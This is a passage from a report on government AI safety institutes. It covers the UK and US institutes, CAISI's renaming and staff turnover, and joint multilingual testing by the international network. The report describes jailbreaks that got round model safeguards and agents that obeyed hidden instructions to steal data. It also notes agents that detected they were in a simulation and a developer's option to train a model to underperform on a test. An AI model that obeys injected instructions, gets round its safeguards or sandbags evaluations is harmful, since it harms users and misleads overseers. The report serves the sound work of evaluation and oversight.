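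De Zoete and Burnikell were similarly careful. They wrote that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. They said more firmly that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

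Some of the strongest language that day came from Burnham. Reuters attributed the statement that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" to the letter. In the official transcript, the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), Burnham says those words after the quotation from the letter ends and introduces them with "It would appear". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) also presents the warning of a "dangerous tipping point" as Burnham's own statement.

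*AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the letter also cited the institute's tests. The letter repeated the finding that AI's hacking ability was growing at an accelerating rate, and added that the strongest models released since February were improving even faster. These results show how quickly one dangerous ability is growing, but not how close companies are to automating AI research, which involves different skills, such as choosing which experiments are worth running.

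The letter is good evidence about the institute's remit. In it, the directors warned about human control of AI, almost two years after ministers gave the institute a name that suggested a focus on espionage and crime. It was their most prominent public intervention. Kyle had kept human control in the remit in 2025, but placed it well below weapons and crime in his account of the institute's work. By late 2026 it was central to the institute's advice to the Prime Minister.

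The letter's effect on policy is harder to isolate. Burnham said that his intervention "has come from the AI Security Institute", but he also credited his conversations with other leaders and with AI companies. In September, he had promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when the UK took over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. On the Friday before the hearing, attackers had hit the Department for Work and Pensions, apparently using AI tools. He might have made a similar speech without the letter, though with less authority.

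Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in 2027. He proposed that people stay in control of AI, developers be open about risks, independent experts check their work, and AI serve the public good. The institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The Prime Minister's Office also pointed to £500 million in the Budget for AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but didn't say how much of it the institute would receive.

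Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies. Byrne asked whether the companies would accept Burnham's principles, noting that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had been talking to the companies and that some people there wanted governments to intervene.

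The Prime Minister's Office said he had "asked the AI companies to be transparent and responsible" and was offering them the institute's help with testing. He did not use the occasion to announce a power to inspect models. Regulation at the point of use would not fill that gap, because an unreleased model that a company uses to build its next one has no customers yet for a regulator to protect.

The government did promise to pass one relevant law, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but described it as covering essential services, data centres and IT providers, not AI developers. Under the bill, a hospital would have to report a serious cyber-attack within 24 hours. Under Burnham's principles, developers should report incidents quickly, but so far this is only a proposal for international agreement.

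## What did the US institute achieve, and what changed when it became CAISI?

The US AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic within a year of its founding. It and the UK institute published detailed tests of a new model from each company. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which kept most of the testing but also had to assess foreign models and oppose foreign regulation. The centre changed more in 2026, when it lost two directors between April and July and stopped publishing its results.

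### No annual review

By November 2024 the UK institute's leaders had published five accounts of its progress, but the US institute does not seem to have published any. Its strategic vision of May 2024 set goals, such as advancing the science of AI safety, but came too early to report results. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, discussed its work that July at an event held by CSIS, a Washington think tank, which published the transcript as *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024).

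Others did look back on the institute's first year. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, marked the first anniversary of President Biden's executive order on AI by describing what the Department of Commerce had done, including "building a national AI safety institute". That credits the department with setting up the institute, but doesn't describe what the institute then achieved. In December 2024 the institute's consortium, a group of companies, other organisations and local governments, met to review its own progress, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*.

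Kelly left in February 2025, a year after her appointment, which would have been the obvious time to write a review. Insurance Journal's report on her departure (2025) summed up her work as the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and collaboration with other countries' institutes. Her institute was small, with about 30 employees in Washington and San Francisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025).

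### Agreements with two companies

Kelly's institute signed a memorandum of understanding with each company in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set out how the institute would get access to "major new models" before and after their release. The institute also planned to work with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

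This was more definite than anything the companies had agreed to at the Bletchley summit. The US institute also achieved it almost six months before the British government signed its memorandum with Anthropic, although the UK had started earlier.

NIST did not say how long before a release the agreements would give testers access to a model, or what would happen if the testers found something alarming. The agreements also did not include Meta, although Nick Clegg had named the US institute as the company's main contact that spring.

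### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The first results under the agreements were for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company released on 22 October 2024. The two institutes published their findings four weeks later. They then tested OpenAI's o1 and published those findings 13 days after its release in December. Each developer had seen the findings before releasing its model.

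The US and UK institutes each ran their own tests on Sonnet, so MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) called the tests "parallel", which is more accurate than "joint". The institutes did compare their methods and their interpretations of the results. The US institute also ran its hacking tests with Inspect, the UK institute's software. It is one of the few identifiable government users of Inspect, which the UK institute often advertises.

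Most of the tests tested the model as an agent. The testers gave it a task and some software tools, carried out the command it proposed, showed it the result, and repeated this until it succeeded or ran out of steps. In the American hacking test, each model had ten attempts at each of 40 public challenges, and the institute counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded.

The table combines the main scores from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. In both, the institutes compared the new model with several already available.

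| Test | Institute | Sonnet | Best rival in Sonnet's test | o1 | Best rival in o1's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking tasks for someone with 1–3 years' experience | UK | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human result) | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
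| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The clearest advance was in hacking, where o1 solved every challenge that any rival solved, plus three in cryptography that no rival did. But no model solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the first human team to solve them more than 75 minutes.

The US institute tested Sonnet's biology skills with multiple-choice questions about practical research, such as interpreting DNA sequences. Sonnet did worse than human experts on most of them, but it beat the experts on DNA and protein sequences once it could use specialised software. The UK institute ran its own biology tests and did not publish the results.

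The institutes tested safeguards only for Sonnet. The US institute tried publicly available jailbreaks, most of which worked, and the UK institute found it could "routinely" get round the safeguards with a mixture of public and private ones. The version of o1 that OpenAI gave the institutes did not have all the protections planned for the public release, so a test of its safeguards would have meant little.

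### How much the scores can bear

Small differences in the table mean very little. In December, the institutes compared o1 with several models, including Sonnet. In the technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gave Sonnet 46% on the British hacking tasks in the second row of the table, up from 36% a month before. There were only 13 tasks at that level, so ten percentage points is little more than one task. The institutes had first tested a pre-release version of Sonnet and may have changed their methods since, but the difference could also be due to chance.

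The same report's summary mistakenly gives o1's score on these tasks as 46%, the same as Sonnet's. The detailed results and NIST's shorter account both give 36%.

The institutes disclosed larger problems. They had limited time with each model, and the early version of o1 often made errors when using tools or formatting answers, which probably lowered its software score. They also spent much less on each task than hiring a person to do it would cost. A determined user could pay for more attempts and better software, so the scores are closer to the minimum the models can do than the maximum.

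In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that the results did not indicate whether any system was "safe or appropriate for release". They also said their scores could not provide "a reliable comparison of capabilities" between models, partly because they had adjusted their agents to suit Sonnet. This adjustment made the institutes less likely to miss a dangerous improvement in the new model, but it could also make other models look weaker than they were.

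The comparisons were still useful for judging how much danger a release would add. If anyone can already use a model that hacks equally well, releasing another adds little. But the standard rises as models improve. If each of five new models scores 3 percentage points higher on the hacking challenges than the last, no single release stands out, even though the total increase is 15 points. To notice this, testers would also need a fixed threshold, which the institutes did not set in either report.

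Neither of NIST's summaries mentions any change that Anthropic or OpenAI made because of the tests. The reports are still more informative than the model counts in the UK institute's reviews. They state which model the institutes tested, when the institutes had access to it, which tasks they used and where they had doubts. Outsiders can also repeat the tests that used public questions.

### Draft guidance

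The institute's other main product was voluntary guidance for developers on how to evaluate and reduce the risk of their models being misused. NIST published the institute's first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. The institute does not seem to have finished the guidance before June 2025.

Guidance of this kind could reach far more companies than testing, since 30 people can examine only a few models a year, but the effect of guidance is harder to trace.

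### From safety to standards

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The institute survived because the Commerce Department had created it under NIST's existing legal powers, as Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, pointed out. That also meant a commerce secretary could remake it without a new law.

Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, did so on 3 June. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had never had the power to limit anyone, since its agreements were voluntary and its guidance was still a draft.

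His department's list of CAISI's functions was closer to the old institute's work than this language suggested.

| Function | US AI Safety Institute | CAISI in June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with developers | Voluntary, with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary, with developers and evaluators | Kept |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Hacking, biology, software and safeguards | "Demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons | Kept, with a narrower purpose |
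| Guidance | Drafts on preventing misuse | Best practices for security, and help with voluntary standards | Kept, under the heading of security |
| Work with other agencies | Help from intelligence, cyber and health experts | Joint work with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence | Kept and extended |
| Foreign models | No published tests | Capabilities, adoption, backdoors and "malign foreign influence" | Added |
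| Other governments | Joint tests and shared methods | Guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology | Added |
| International standards | Guidelines to support safe AI worldwide | US "dominance" | More competitive |
| Science of AI safety | A founding aim | No mention | Dropped from the list |

The word "safety" appears in the department's statement only as part of the old name. The phrase "demonstrable risks" may also have been meant to exclude more speculative dangers, such as people losing control of AI. The British government had renamed its institute four months earlier and kept loss of control in the institute's remit. But the American statement lists its examples of risks after the words "such as", which left CAISI free to study others if its leaders wanted to.

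The new diplomatic role was awkward for a testing body. British and American testers had just shared methods and findings on two unreleased models. If the British government had proposed a law requiring developers to allow such tests, CAISI might have had to argue against it on behalf of American companies.

### Was it the same institute under a new name?

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw CAISI as largely a continuation of the old institute. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie quoted him as welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson also wanted Congress to give CAISI enough money and authority. His organisation had led a coalition in support of the old institute, so it had a reason to emphasise continuity, especially if it wanted a good relationship with the new leadership.

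In an opinion article a month later, Carvao (2025) saw "a deeper change in national priorities", from reducing long-term risks and being accountable to the public to innovation, speed and competition with other countries. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the body would focus more on the potential of commercial AI but would still evaluate safety and vulnerabilities.

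Carson was right about much of the daily work. In the months after the change, CAISI's testers kept looking for flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products, and OpenAI took no more than a business day to fix one of the flaws they found. Kelly's institute had promised in August 2024 to give the companies this kind of feedback on safety. CAISI was arguably better at it, since neither company had described specific repairs after the joint tests of 2024.

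CAISI's published evaluations fit Carvao's reading better. The old institute had published tests of two new American models. The best-known CAISI evaluation, from 30 September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 sets of tests. CAISI concluded that the DeepSeek models lagged behind in performance, cost, security and adoption.

DeepSeek's models were much less secure than the American ones. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on that model were also on average 12 times as likely as agents based on leading American models to obey an attacker's instructions that were unrelated to the user's task. CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found it the most capable Chinese model at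 that point, though behind the best American ones.

A government has good reasons to do this work. Many American companies use Chinese models because they are cheap, and a company that is about to give one access to its email needs to know how easily an attacker could take over the model. DeepSeek and Moonshot let people download their models, so CAISI could test them without the developers' permission, whatever the state of relations with China.

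The method makes some of the results hard to interpret. CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's models and ran them on its own servers, while many American models are available only through their developer's service, which may add filters outside the model itself. Comparing the two is fair for a customer who will use each product as it comes, but it reveals less about the models themselves, since a business that runs DeepSeek's model can add its own filters. Because CAISI used its own servers, its tests also could not show what happens to people's data when they use DeepSeek's own app.

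The "12 times" figure is also hard to interpret without the baseline rate. If American agents obey an attacker in 1% of cases, a rate 12 times as high is 12%, and if they obey in 5%, it is 60%. A company might accept a 12% rate for some purposes, but hardly 60%.

Another test measured how often models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek's models repeated them about four times as often as the American models did. The test was within CAISI's instructions, which covered foreign influence. But the US centre was examining political bias in foreign models seven months after British ministers had told their institute not to work on bias. CAISI did not publish a similar study of American models' errors in favour of the United States.

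The biggest change from 2024 was in how officials used the results. In 2024 the two institutes warned readers not to rank models by their scores. In 2025 CAISI's main conclusion was a ranking, and Lutnick announced that it showed American AI dominating its rival. The ranking was probably correct, since the gaps on many tests were far larger than the one or two tasks that separated some of the models in 2024. But when a government presents a test result as a national victory, it makes it harder for its testers to publish a later result that favors the rival.

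### Two directors in three months

Around April 2026, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI, according to Reuters, citing The Information. They were Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office later asked companies to keep new models from British testers.

That month the government also appointed Collin Burns as CAISI's director and removed him within days. In *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, the journalist Сизов (2026) reports that, according to the Washington Post's sources, officials pushed Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in dispute with the administration. If that was the reason, it would be a serious obstacle to recruitment, because most people who know how to test frontier models learned it at one of the few companies that build them.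 The UK institute had hired two of its early leaders from such companies.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months and gave no public reason. His departure left the centre "without a permanent head", as Stanciuc (2026) put it in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head, according to Bennet (2026) in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. He still held both jobs in November.

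During Fall's few months at CAISI, the government made some of its most important decisions about AI models without giving the centre a visible part in them. In June the Commerce Department itself imposed export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Lutnick lifted them at the end of the month, saying he was satisfied with Anthropic's safety plans. Judging such plans is close to CAISI's purpose, but Сизов describes the centre as uninvolved. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate work on fixing security flaws, and did not name CAISI among the participating bodies.

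That month Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an independent standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the US securities industry's self-regulatory body. CAISI already had the job of helping industry with standards, so his proposal suggests that at least one of the companies it worked with did not think CAISI was enough.

### A secret test and a withheld framework

CAISI's remit covers unclassified evaluations. The executive order of 2 June 2026 created a separate, classified process for measuring how well new models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and code-breaking, helps set the threshold and decides which models have crossed it. Those models go through the 30-day government review, after which "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, get early access.

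In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake, and that the government had not published any criteria for becoming a trusted partner. She proposed that independent research centres that already work for the Defense Department check the evaluations, and that NIST publish the criteria.

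The UK institute's reason for keeping its test questions confidential also applies to the hacking test, and a developer that wanted to avoid a review might train a model to do badly on it. Neither reason justifies withholding the criteria for trusted partners, since a power company could read them without learning anything about how to attack a power station.

Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House finished the framework on 3 August but withheld the text, the measures testers would use and the date companies would start. Reuters reported in October that the centre has a role in the framework, but without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether it leads the tests, assists the NSA or only talks to the companies.

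By August the centre had also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular models performed, and members of Congress had started to ask why. An Associated Press report in November, carried by ABC News, gave no official explanation. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

The need to keep dangerous details secret can't by itself explain CAISI's silence about American models. In 2024 the two institutes published dozens of pages on each model and left out what they considered too sensitive, including all the British results on biology. The UK institute was still publishing detailed results in 2026, for named American models with abilities far beyond those of o1.

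The lack of a permanent head may partly explain this, since an acting head with another full-time job may hesitate to approve a report that could annoy a company or the White House. Or the centre's staff may now spend most of their time on classified work. The official silence makes it hard to choose between these explanations.

### A law and a budget

Despite the turnover, the centre had support in Congress. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish it in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill, by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032.

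That would be twice its 2026 budget, which Congress had set at "up to" $10 million. But an authorisation only sets the amount Congress may provide. A separate spending law has to supply the money each year, and it can supply less.

Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" for everything the centre would have to do. He proposed amendments to give it $100 million a year, slightly more than the UK institute's funding, and to remove a cap on the number of technical experts it could hire. He withdrew both, saying nobody yet knew the right numbers. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, supported a larger sum but did not want to endanger the bill's progress. OpenAI also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

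Writing the centre's functions into law might matter more than the money. By then the centre had survived the repeal of one president's order and a reorganisation by another president's commerce secretary, neither of which required a vote in Congress. If the functions were in law, a secretary could still neglect them or appoint a weak director, but could not simply remove them. The bill would not by itself require companies to submit their models.

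The committee's vote was only the first stage. Obernolte was also working with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan on a broader bill that would establish the centre in law and override many state laws on AI. That could win the support of companies that dislike the state laws, but it would tie a popular proposal to a much more controversial one. By November, the centre still did not seem to have a basis in law.

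### CAISSI and the White House

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in government use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), whose title welcomes "The Era of Super Intelligence". By 12 October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a change that had little to do with the centre itself.

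Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, but Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not mean the centre has stopped testing ordinary models. NIST's description of CAISSI lists much the same functions as Lutnick's department did in June 2025. CAISSI was the centre's third name in 16 months, and the House bill would have given it a fourth.

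The change in who directs the staff matters more. Reuters reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told The Information that there had been problems coordinating with the Commerce Department and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions about AI were made. That month, Trump also put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal work on AI.

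A month later, the Associated Press gave a slightly different account. Two former government officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked there. An informal arrangement could be a first step in the planned move or a substitute for it. It is also harder to scrutinise than a formal one, because nobody has to put in writing who can give the testers orders.

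Critics told the agency that political appointees might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The objection has some force, but the centre was only partly independent before. It had always belonged to a department whose head the president appoints, and Lutnick had already used one of its reports to celebrate American AI. Being part of NIST, a technical agency with a long record of measuring things for people who disagree about policy, did give it some distance from the president, and testers who report to his own advisers lose most of that.

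The argument for moving closer is that independence is little use if nobody consults the centre. If the centre had no say over Mythos and Fable in June, its expertise made no difference to one of the government's biggest decisions about AI that year. An official down the corridor from Kratsios could explain within an hour why a test result is more or less alarming than it looks. The UK institute's experience supports this argument. Its directors' letter of November 2026 reached Parliament because the Prime Minister read from it.

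But the British directors published their letter, and their institute continued to publish test results that anyone could compare with it. CAISI is moving towards the White House without publishing anything comparable. If its testers warn that a model is dangerous and the White House allows the release anyway, the public may never learn of the warning. The public also wouldn't know to credit CAISI if its advice stopped a bad decision.

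Supporters of the move also told the Associated Press that it might bring more money. The White House can ask for a larger budget and support Obernolte's bill, which would probably help win Republican votes. But Congress decides the amount, and its members had been asking since August where the centre's reports had gone.

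## What have other countries' institutes and their joint network delivered?

Institutes outside the UK and the US have mostly written guidance, translated tests and studied how to run them, and have published little about testing models before release. Japan's institute publishes a full account of its work every year. The network that links the institutes ran three joint testing exercises in 2024 and 2025, and the participants learned a lot about how tests go wrong. The network completed its first common guidance only in July 2026. The UK institute's strongest claim of international influence is its work on the International AI Safety Report, which now has two full editions.

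### Japan's annual reports

Japan AISI sums up its activities every fiscal year. The latest summary, *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), covers the year to March 2026. It is much drier than the UK reviews. Most of it is a list of publications, working groups and meetings, nearly all with dates and links, and the institute rarely claims to be the first or the best at anything.

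Most of the publications are guidance for businesses on how to evaluate an AI system, attack one to find its weaknesses, manage data, respond when something goes wrong, and set up the job of chief AI officer. The institute's staff also help write technical standards. Its definition of AI safety includes fairness and privacy, so its remit is wider in this respect than that of the UK institute, which may not focus on bias.

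It seems to do much less testing. In September 2025 it released a free tool that companies can use to test their own systems, and about ten companies joined a task force to improve it. That October it signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic, but it does not list a test of any Anthropic model among its activities. Its plans include "Develop in-house capabilities for AI evaluation", which suggests that it could not yet do much testing alone. The institute is also small, with roughly 30 staff according to a news story carried by Arya News Agency, which also reported that a draft government plan called for doubling that number "immediately".

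Japan AISI reports at least one outcome, which is that a government subcommittee on AI security used the institute's list of known attacks on AI systems as reference material. The institute also reports that about 100 people took part in a public meeting about the testing tool, but not how many companies use the tool.

The Japanese institute's annual report includes at least six items from February and March 2025, before the fiscal year began in April. Among them are new versions of its two main guides. Most of these items were probably too late for the previous annual report, which came out in early February 2025, but year-to-year comparisons of Japan's output should still count them in the previous fiscal year.

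### South Korea, Singapore and Canada

South Korea's institute opened on 27 November 2024, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024). It belongs to the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government-funded research body. The government planned to start with ten ETRI staff and some people on loan, and to add about 20 more after 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. The first director, Kim Myung-joo, said the institute was not a regulator and would help Korean companies expand abroad. The Asia Business Daily also reported a shortage of staff for international work in *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*.

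The Korean institute publishes its work piece by piece on its website. Some of this work is more about the politics of AI than about AI models. Korea AISI's *Release of the Third AI Safety Forecast Report* (2026) describes a quarterly forecast for which researchers measured how closely keywords from three months of news stories were connected. "Regulation" was the most central keyword, and the institute concluded that AI safety was moving from voluntary promises to formal governance. But the method measures what journalists write about, so "regulation" could rank first in a quarter when governments argued about new laws but passed none.

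Singapore's institute puts more effort into testing. Singapore built Moonshot, a free evaluation tool comparable to the UK's Inspect. It also co-leads the network's work on testing, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*. In late 2024, a Singaporean government agency ran a competition with Humane Intelligence, Rumman Chowdhury's organisation. Over 350 people from nine countries tried to get four language models to produce stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

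Canada's institute is most visible in the joint tests, where its staff translated questions into Cantonese and Farsi and graded the answers. The EU and Australia have published short notices announcing that they took part in the third exercise: the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). These notices do not review a year's work.

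### What the Network promised in 2024

The UK institute began its international work with bilateral agreements. It signed one with the US institute in April 2024, and that agreement led to the joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. On 20 May it announced a partnership with Canada, under which the two countries' institutes would share expertise and lend each other staff. Less is public about the Canadian partnership, and Ilott and Leung did not mention it in their anniversary review six months later.

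The International Network of AI Safety Institutes had ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China was not among them, although it had signed the UK's declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park a year earlier.

In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), the members set out plans in four areas:

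- **Research:** study the risks and abilities of advanced AI, and share the most relevant results.
- **Testing:** work towards common best practices, possibly through joint exercises.
- **Guidance:** find shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret test results.
- **Inclusion:** share information and tools with countries in all regions and at all levels of development.

Each of the four plans contains the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and none has a deadline. The members did not promise to give each other access to models or to act on each other's findings. These loose terms probably helped ten governments agree, but they also make it almost impossible to show that the Network has broken a promise.

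### Three joint testing exercises

| Results first published | Led by | Models | Languages | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | 14, in one of the three tests | School maths, reading and general knowledge |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and UK | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | 10 | Harmful requests and hacking |
| July 2025 | Singapore and UK | Four unnamed models, with two more as judges | 9, outside the hacking tests | Fraud, leaks of private data and hacking |

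The first exercise was a trial run to see whether three institutes would get the same results, and at first they did not. The participants acknowledged that at least two of the three public tests were probably too easy to reveal anything new about Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download.

On the maths test, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported scores of 96.4% from the US team, 94.8% from the UK team and 89.9% from the Singaporean team. The teams then read each other's code and traced the differences to how their software picked out the model's final answer and how much they let the model write. A model that runs out of space before answering gets no marks, even if its reasoning is correct. After Singapore fixed its set-up, its score rose to 96.2%.

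The reading test produced a larger gap without any such error. The UK team gave the model basic instructions and got a score of 73.3, while the US team spent longer improving its instructions and got 82.7. Both results are legitimate, but the US score is closer to what the model can do for a skilled user, which matters more in a test for dangerous abilities. A difference of more than nine points could also reorder the models in many rankings.

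### Testing safeguards in ten languages

The second exercise addressed a more practical problem, which is that developers test their safeguards mostly in English. A model might therefore refuse a harmful request in English but help with the same request in Telugu. The participants translated about 700 English prompts into other languages, producing more than 6,000 translations. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks.

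Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, reported that one of the two models tested gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. They named both models but did not disclose which got which score. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Jailbreaks were the biggest problem, and at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Surprisingly, both models did worse on privacy in English than in some other languages.

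The exercise also showed how unreliable automatic grading can be. A third AI model graded every answer, and people who knew the language then checked its grades. They disagreed with it on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. These error rates are as large as the gaps between languages that the institutes were trying to measure, so relying on the AI grades alone could have hidden a real gap or produced a false one.

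The AI judge often made mistakes when a model began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model recommended professional advice but also explained what the test would need. The judge accepted this answer because of the warning, but the human graders rejected it.

Translation also caused problems. Translation software often produced Mandarin instead of Cantonese, and literal translations kept foreign names that no local user would type. Some prompts stopped making sense in another country. One concerned the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had expired in 2016 under Canadian law, and the Canadian team was grading the Cantonese answers by that law.

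The hacking part of the exercise was large but revealed little. The UK ran more than 130,000 prompts on Mistral Large, and Japan and South Korea translated tests to see whether the model hacked less well in their languages. But the summary in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives no answer.

### Testing agents

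For the third exercise, the institutes gave models simulated tools, such as email and banking software, and watched how the models used them. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless, but the model would encounter a hidden instruction to steal data or money. In a third group, the model could do damage by mistake, for example by sending private information to the wrong one of two people with the same name.

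Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the better of the two agents behaved acceptably in 46% of cases on average and the other in 23%. These results were much worse than those of the second exercise, and the researchers suggested that agents may be harder to make safe than chatbots. That may be true, but the two exercises used different models and tasks, and the scores do not measure safety alone. In the third group of tasks, an agent that did nothing dangerous still failed if it could not get its tools to work.

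Incompetence could also make an agent look safer than it was. On tasks about private data, the weaker agent scored 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team reviewed the agent's actions and found that it often started to follow harmful instructions but failed to carry them out. The team expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language. This is probably the most useful finding of the three exercises, because a developer that saw only the scores could have concluded that the agent was safer in Farsi.

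The AI judges did worse than before. On average, one disagreed with the human graders about 23% of the time and the other about 28%. The human graders also sometimes disagreed with each other, for example on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some agents also detected that they were in a simulation. One helped invent an identity for a US social security application and advised using such "simulations" responsibly.

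The UK led a separate study of hacking tests, working with the EU and Australia. The three teams gave two models the same challenges many times and changed one setting at a time, such as how much text the model could process before it had to stop. One model ran out of this allowance on about 81% of the harder tasks it failed. But doubling the allowance barely helped, because the model mostly repeated itself.

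The testers also found faults in the tests. The instructions for one challenge called a file "encrypt.txt", but its name was "encrypt.py", and this caused four of one model's ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical problems in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. The tasks were still solvable, but the scores may understate what the models could do.

The report contradicts itself about the effect of "temperature", a setting the testers varied to make a model's output more or less random. In the detailed results, higher temperatures hurt Model E and made little difference to Model F. The list of key findings reverses the two models, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* repeats the reversed version. The report's advice to try out the settings on each model before a full test holds either way. But because the institutes did not name the models,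 outsiders can't rerun the test to find out which version is right.

UK AISI called this the largest testing exercise that Network members had run, with about 1,500 tasks. There were 156 distinct tasks, each in nine languages, or 1,404 in all. Translating a task doesn't create a new one, though it does take work, and Seah and colleagues describe how difficult it was to translate the agents' tools.

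The US played a smaller part in each successive exercise. Its institute helped to lead the first and supplied "input and analysis" for part of the second. It was not among the participants in the third, which the Network published six weeks after the Commerce Department turned the institute into CAISI. However, the hacking study used software that the American centre had written.

### How the Network lost the word "safety"

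In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became the Network's coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the new name to the Network's "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of evaluation to keep pace with AI. It also links the Network's work to public trust, new jobs and business growth. The word "safety" appears in the announcement only as part of the old name.

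In his review that month, Beaumont presented the change as progress, writing that the Network had "evolved" and that its new name showed a shared commitment to rigorous, evidence-driven work. He also wrote that the institute had helped to launch the Network "two years ago", but the Network was 13 months old.

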